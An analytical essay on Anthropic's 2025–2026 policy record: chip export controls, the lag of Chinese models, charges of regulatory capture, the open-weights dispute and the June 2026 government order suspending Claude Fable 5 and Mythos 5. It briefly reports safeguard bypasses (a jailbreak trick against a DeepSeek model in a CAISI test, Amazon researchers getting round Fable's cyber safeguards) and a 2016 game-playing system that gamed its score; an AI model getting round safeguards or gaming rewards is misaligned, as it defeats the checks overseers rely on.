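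A rule that took effect on 19 November requires exporters to get a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is roughly 760 H100s, and linked data centres count together. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres that already serve such customers above that level have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies. At the same time, BIS formally removed most of the diffusion rule, including its export classification for model weights, even though Anthropic had twice asked for controls on some weights.

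Congress was meanwhile considering three bills, all of which Anthropic supports:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would bar sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. Congress would also get 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would require companies to track AI chips that they ship abroad.
- The MATCH Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

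The bills led Anthropic to break with much of its own industry. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association whose members include Google, OpenAI and Nvidia, asked Congress to remove all three bills from the annual defence bill. ITI argued that they would hurt American dominance in world markets, and called an 18-month wait "an eternity". Curi (2026) reported in *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* that Anthropic left ITI in September 2026 over the group's opposition to the bills.

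On 3 December Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the bills, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal described Scott's approval as the last one needed to add them to the defence bill. They had not become law by 5 December, and a similar measure was dropped from the previous year's defence bill after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support.

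### How the forecast and the chip figures have held up

In April 2025 Anthropic wrote that powerful AI could be 18 to 36 months away, or between late October 2026 and late April 2028. In May 2026 it still wrote that such AI "may be close at hand". By December 2026 AI had met part of Anthropic's definition. It had solved famous mathematical problems that had been open for decades, and the leading models often finished software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. But the definition also requires Nobel-level ability in most other fields, work that can last for weeks, and control of laboratory equipment and robots. The forecast looks plausible, but no system had clearly fulfilled it by December 2026.

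The claim that China cannot make competitive chips has also held up fairly well, although Anthropic's 2025 evidence for it was uneven. Its April comment compared chips by how much arithmetic they do per watt of power:

| Chip | Speed (trillion operations per second) | Speed per watt |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 (2020) | 312 | 0.78 |
| Huawei Ascend 910 (2019) | 320 | 0.91 |
| Nvidia GB200 (2024) | 2,500 | 2.08 |
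| Huawei Ascend 910C (2024) | 780 | 1.04 |

Huawei's newer chip is only 14 percent faster per watt than its older one, but more than twice as fast overall. Efficiency matters less in a country with plenty of electricity, and Anthropic's 2028 paper lists "abundant and cheap energy" among China's strengths. Production is a better measure than efficiency. The April comment reported that only about 20 percent of Huawei's leading chips came out of the factory without defects, and that this share had not improved since 2020. China also cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, and it makes little of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

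As far as the known cases show, smuggling has not given China millions of chips either. Amodei wrote in 2025 that $1 billion of trade can be hidden but that $10 billion is hard to hide. The Supermicro case involves an alleged $2.5 billion, which would have bought only about 106,000 H100s at the price Anthropic used in April 2025. Renting chips abroad was a bigger weakness in Amodei's argument because Chinese companies could do it without smuggling until November 2026.

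The LessWrong post *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* raised a different problem, that China could steal the first powerful models almost immediately, so a shortage of training chips might not keep it from having them. One reader replied that China would probably still lack the compute to run stolen models on a competitive scale. This is a fair answer, but it means the American advantage depends on laboratory security and chips for running models, as well as on training.

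### Why Chinese models are only months behind

If China has so few chips, its models should be further behind than they are. In January 2025 Amodei judged that DeepSeek's V3 was close to American models seven to ten months older. In May 2026 Anthropic said the American lead was "at least several months", and the best Chinese models were still some months behind in December. These comparisons are loose, but they don't show the growing lead that Amodei expected.

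His fourfold rate can be used to estimate roughly how long a lag a given shortage of chips should cause. A developer with an eleventh of its rival's compute would need about 21 months for falling costs to make up the difference. If it also tripled its own compute every year, the rate Anthropic's April comment gave for Chinese developers, it would need about 12 months. Anthropic's target of 12 to 24 months is therefore reasonable if tighter controls produced an elevenfold gap. By the same arithmetic, a six-month lag corresponds to a compute gap of only about two to four times.

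Some of the discrepancy arises because Huawei's 4 percent compares only two companies' production. It leaves out the American chips that China bought legally or smuggled, and those that its companies rent abroad. Anthropic cited a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on American chips in Southeast Asia.

The effect of distillation is harder to weigh. Distillation lets a developer copy abilities that another company paid to develop, and Anthropic cited a Chinese state-owned outlet that called it the "back door" that Chinese developers depend on. But Anthropic did not estimate how many months of progress distillation accounts for. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the answer, because a crackdown would protect its products from cheaper imitators.

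Chinese engineers have also made real advances. In his 2025 essay, Amodei took no position on distillation and credited DeepSeek with "genuine and impressive innovations". DeepSeek had found a better way to manage the intermediate results that a model stores as it generates text. It had also gone further than others with a design that uses only part of the model for each token. Anthropic replied in 2026 that efficiency multiplies compute and cannot replace it, since researchers need chips to test their ideas. Although this explains why more chips would help China, it doesn't explain why China has done so well with fewer.

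It is also easier to follow than to lead, and DeepSeek could produce R1 cheaply once OpenAI had shown that training a model to reason would work. Amodei expected keeping up to become harder as companies spent more on that kind of training, but several Chinese companies have kept up for almost two years. Anthropic may well be right that rented chips and distillation explain much of this, and the November rule should provide a test. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, access to American chips mattered a great deal. If they do not, engineering skill and the advantages of following probably mattered more than Anthropic has acknowledged.

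### Self-sufficiency and the race

Critics have long worried that controls would push China to solve its chip problem. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the restrictions might be speeding up China's AI progress, because its engineers were learning to do more with less, while costing American companies sales. A similar argument applies to Chinese chipmakers, which gain customers whenever Washington keeps Nvidia out of the Chinese market.

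Anthropic answered that China had set out to build its own chip industry years before the controls, and that its chipmakers were still far behind. It also quoted an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that importing American chips would slow the country's push for self-sufficiency. The early start shows that China would have invested anyway, but not that it would have invested as much. Huawei's output could grow quickly even as its share falls from 4 to 2 percent, if Nvidia's output grows faster, so the fall does not mean that Huawei is failing. On the evidence so far, the controls have slowed China, but any resulting gain in its self-sufficiency may not be visible for years.

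The other major objection is that talk of defeating China encourages both countries to rush to build dangerous technology. Anthropic replied that if the two countries are nearly level, companies will feel pressure to release models without proper testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate them. A long lead, it said, would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules and a stronger position in safety talks with China. Anthropic also pointed to weaker precautions at Chinese companies. In a test by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models.

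But a lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses the extra time for safety work. American companies would still compete with one another even if every Chinese developer were two years behind, and none of Anthropic's requests in the 2028 paper would require an American company to slow down or test its models more carefully. China also has little reason to see the policy as a safety measure when the policy's stated aim is a "commanding" American lead. In July 2026, China denounced the three chip bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

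## The charge of regulatory capture and the controls on Anthropic's own models

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation serves a firm or industry instead of the public. Critics have applied the term to nearly everything Anthropic asks of government, but they are making three separate accusations, and different evidence is relevant to each.

| Accusation | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would weaken it |
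|---|---|---|
| Safety rules burden smaller rivals | Duties that cost a start-up about as much as a large company | Exemptions for small companies; rules that fall mainly on Anthropic |
| Chip controls and limits on Chinese models remove foreign rivals | Requests that protect Anthropic's sales but do little for security | Opposition to bans that would help Anthropic; lost revenue |
| Warnings of danger are a sales tactic | Warnings that go beyond Anthropic's own findings | Warnings that cost it customers or government support |

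Evidence about motive can't settle whether a policy is good, since a rule can profit Anthropic and still protect the public.

### Sacks and the state laws

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House "AI czar", made the best-known accusation on 14 October 2025. He wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

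Sacks was responding to *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, an essay by Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy (Clark, 2025). Clark compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. When the child turns on the light, the shapes turn out to be a pile of clothes, but Clark wrote that AI is "a real and mysterious creature". He asked for very little regulation. He wanted the public to force AI companies to publish data on the things people worry about, such as jobs, mental health and AI systems with the wrong goals. He wrote that "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things", which a suspicious reader could interpret as a plan to use a crisis to get more regulation.

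The quarrel was mostly about state laws. The White House had supported the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which Anthropic opposed. After the moratorium failed, Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California law on AI safety, according to Axios' *New AI battle* (2025). Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, accused safety groups of using California to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country".

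Clark replied to Sacks that working with start-ups had changed Anthropic's views on regulation and on the importance of a federal standard, according to Gizmodo. A week later, on 21 October, Amodei published a longer answer. He said Anthropic was not alone in opposing the moratorium, which the Senate had rejected by 99 votes to 1. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols, and he said it exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that tens of thousands of start-ups were Anthropic's customers and that harming them would make no sense.

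The exemption is good evidence against Sacks's charge. Anthropic's revenue was running at $7 billion a year, so it had to comply with the whole law, while most start-ups did not. Amodei slightly overstated the exemption, because smaller companies that train frontier models still have a few duties, such as reporting serious safety incidents. His point about start-ups being customers is weaker, because it applies to those that build products on Claude but not to those that train competing models.

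In March 2026 Sacks broadened the charge, saying that Anthropic wanted "a permissioning regime in Washington for chips and models". According to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy site, he allowed that the company's motives might be ideological but still called the result capture because it "plays into the hands of the big companies". By that definition, most safety regulation is capture, since large companies can nearly always comply more cheaply than small ones.

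In August, Sacks warned against a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, Kahn (2026) answered that big restaurant chains probably also find food safety rules easier to follow than small restaurants do, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison favors Anthropic, because opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model.

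In 2025 Anthropic had mainly wanted disclosure. By July 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), it had proposed a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration to screen advanced models before release. Amodei maintained that Anthropic tries "very hard" to design rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones, usually by exempting companies with low revenue, small training budgets or less capable models.

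Such exemptions cover only small companies, so a start-up would lose its exemption just as it became a serious competitor, and the required work could be expensive. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company doubled the staff working on cybersecurity safeguards in the month before it released one model. If regulators expected that much from every company, a newcomer would struggle. Sacks's charge is therefore more plausible for mandatory screening than for SB 53.

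The bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress fits his charge less well. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October 2026. The draft would not require model evaluators to have a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic conceded was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

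A company that hoped to use regulation to crush small rivals would have asked for stricter rules than these. But companies can also capture regulation by keeping it weak. A leading developer invites that suspicion when it privately circulates a bill that makes it hard for the government to act against developers.

### Nvidia's complaint and Anthropic's interest in chips

Nvidia's complaint concerned chip exports. When it dismissed the smuggling stories as "tall tales", it also accused Anthropic of trying to "manipulate regulators". In June 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said of Amodei that "he believes that AI is so scary that only they should do it", Fortune (2025) reported. Amodei called the idea that he wanted to control the industry an "outrageous lie", according to Fortune (2025). Huang later described chief executives who ask for regulation as "deeply conflicted", TechSpot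 reported. In July 2026 he said that some companies hoped for "regulations to their advantage", according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026). He did not name Anthropic in either of these later remarks. Huang also has a conflict of interest, because export controls reduce Nvidia's sales.

Anthropic stands to gain from the controls. If chips are as scarce as Anthropic claimed in its April 2025 comment, a chip that Nvidia cannot export might go to an American developer instead. Anthropic would also face weaker Chinese competitors. Two of its largest investors, Amazon and Google, design AI chips that compete with Nvidia's, so they might benefit if Nvidia sold less abroad.

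The investors' interest is not clear-cut, because the diffusion rule would also have limited where Amazon and Google could build their own data centres. The two companies also do not reliably take Anthropic's side, as both showed in the summer of 2026.

Amodei's best evidence that Anthropic has made sacrifices is its refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control. He wrote in October 2025 that no other frontier AI company did this, and that it meant "forgoing significant short-term revenue". He gave no figure, so the claim is hard to weigh. The policy also benefits Anthropic commercially by making it harder for Chinese developers to train their models on Claude's outputs.

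### The open-weights dispute

The argument about foreign rivals resumed in July 2026. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, came close to the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). It was an open-weight model, meaning that anyone could download its weights. The Trump administration began to consider restrictions on Chinese models.

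On 24 July, Nvidia and other companies published a letter against such restrictions, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It argues that open models increase competition, and that relying on a few closed ones creates "single points of failure". None of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* pointed out, so they had little to lose by signing. But Google and OpenAI, which do sell such access, signed within days. So did Amazon's cloud division, according to Brandon How's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei denies call to ban open-weight models*. Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined.

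Some critics concluded that Anthropic wanted a ban to protect its business. In a post that Anthropic published on 27 July, Amodei replied that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wrote that banning American companies from using Chinese models would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He conceded that such a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but said this had never been his goal.

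He refused to sign because the letter claimed that open models make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely. In biology, for example, a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while vaccines and other defences take years. He wanted chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed.

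Anthropic's two 2025 filings support his denial. Anthropic did not ask for a ban on open models in either filing, although in both it requested export restrictions on "certain model weights" without exempting published ones. Its opposition to a ban, which would have removed cheap competitors, is also the clearest case of Anthropic turning down a commercial advantage.

The measures Amodei did support would still help Anthropic. A crackdown on distillation would protect its sales, and mandatory tests might be harder for open models to pass. Amodei wrote that developers cannot easily put safeguards on open models or withdraw the models after release. A test that took this into account could block an open model and allow a closed one with the same abilities. Safety might justify that, but developers of closed models, such as Anthropic, would benefit.

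### Whether the warnings are a sales tactic

Anthropic talks about danger more than its main competitor does. A Financial Times analysis counted five words about risk, regulation or restrictions in every 1,000 that Anthropic or Amodei published in 2026, against 0.6 for OpenAI and its chief executive, according to Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026). The count does not establish Anthropic's motive, because a warning that a model is unusually good at hacking can also advertise its capability to customers. Anthropic has also exaggerated when doing so helped its case, as it did with the smuggling examples.

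However, Clark and Amodei were writing about the problem years before they were selling Claude. In December 2016, when both worked at OpenAI, they published a post about an AI system playing a boat-racing video game. Instead of finishing the race, the system circled the same spot, crashing and catching fire, because that scored more points. People at competing companies, who have no reason to advertise Claude, share the concern. In July 2026 Anthropic joined more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies in a petition asking the government to help develop ways to "deliberately pace" frontier AI.

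The political damage to Anthropic is real but harder to interpret. The Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk" in February 2026 after it refused to let the military use Claude for "all lawful purposes". That dispute was about surveillance and autonomous weapons, not chips or safety laws, so the designation is only loosely a result of Anthropic's policy requests. It did no visible harm to sales. By August, revenue was running at $65 billion a year, more than seven times the pace at the end of 2025, according to a Bloomberg report that Kahn cites.

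### The June 2026 controls

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive work. A week earlier, Trump had issued an executive order on voluntary cooperation between the government and AI developers over new models.

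Amazon called officials on 11 June to report that its researchers had got round some of Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies also contacted the administration, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order applied to people in allied countries, foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Nolan (2026) reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that the government had never before used export controls to stop access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

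The two sides disagree about what led to the order. Sacks said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. A White House official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to IAPP. Another official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness". Officials said the bypass had given access to Mythos's full hacking abilities, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

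People close to Anthropic said that the government gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw the models without providing details of the threat, and that the company never refused to fix anything. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the bypass had exposed only a few minor, previously known software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report.

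Anthropic has better evidence than the government on how serious the bypass was. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. Anthropic had given her the report, but the government has published nothing to support its more alarming account. It is harder to judge who behaved badly during the phone calls. Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow, and officials may have taken this as a refusal to act. Within three weeks Anthropic had a new filter that blocked the reported method more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocked more harmless requests.

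### Access and weights

The order did not do what Anthropic had requested in 2025. A foreign buyer or thief who gets a copy of the weights can remove the model's safeguards and use it permanently. A control on weights is therefore much like a control on chips, because both keep something from leaving the country. A customer with only access to the model sends requests to a server and receives answers. The weights stay on the server, and Anthropic can monitor the customer or cut them off.

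Anthropic sells access to its models and keeps their weights secret, so a control on weights would cost it little, though it might need licences for overseas data centres. A control on access stops it from selling to most of the world.

The department's legal authority for the order was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order relied on a law allowing interim controls on emerging technologies and on a regulation about goods that might reach foreign military intelligence services. The regulation is aimed at particular countries, including China and Russia, but the order covered all foreigners. BIS had also said in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. A bill to give BIS power over remote access was still before Congress,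 which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought BIS lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

The Commerce Department let selected partners use Mythos again on 26 June and withdrew the whole order on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited BIS's evaluation of the risks that the models "now presented", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Citing a change in risk left the department free to claim the same power again.

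The order also undermined the AI Action Plan's goal of getting other countries to adopt American AI. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models*, argued that the order would push allies to build their own systems, and counted 46 countries already funding such projects. Critics had made much the same objection to the diffusion rule, which Anthropic supported.

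### What the order means for the capture charge

The order is strong evidence that Anthropic did not control the regulators in June 2026, because a captured agency would not have shut down Anthropic's newest product while leaving competitors' models on sale. But a company can seek favourable rules and fail to get them, so the order is weak evidence about what Anthropic wants.

Anthropic's response is more informative, because on the day it lost its best models it repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". If Anthropic had supported such powers only because it expected them to hurt others, it would have had good reason to change its mind.

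The settlement, however, gave Anthropic more influence over future rules. Anthropic promised the government early access to its most advanced models, and staff and computing power for testing them. It is also working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for judging how serious a bypass is, and hopes this work will become the basis for industry-wide rules. Those companies have expertise that the government needs, but they could write a standard that suits themselves.

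The administration had created something close to the permission system that Sacks accused Anthropic of wanting. An official told Axios that any model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the government before release. On 26 June another developer limited its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to Mayer Brown. Sacks had supported the order against Anthropic, but in August he still argued that an AI regulator would leave models waiting in "long queues" for approval.
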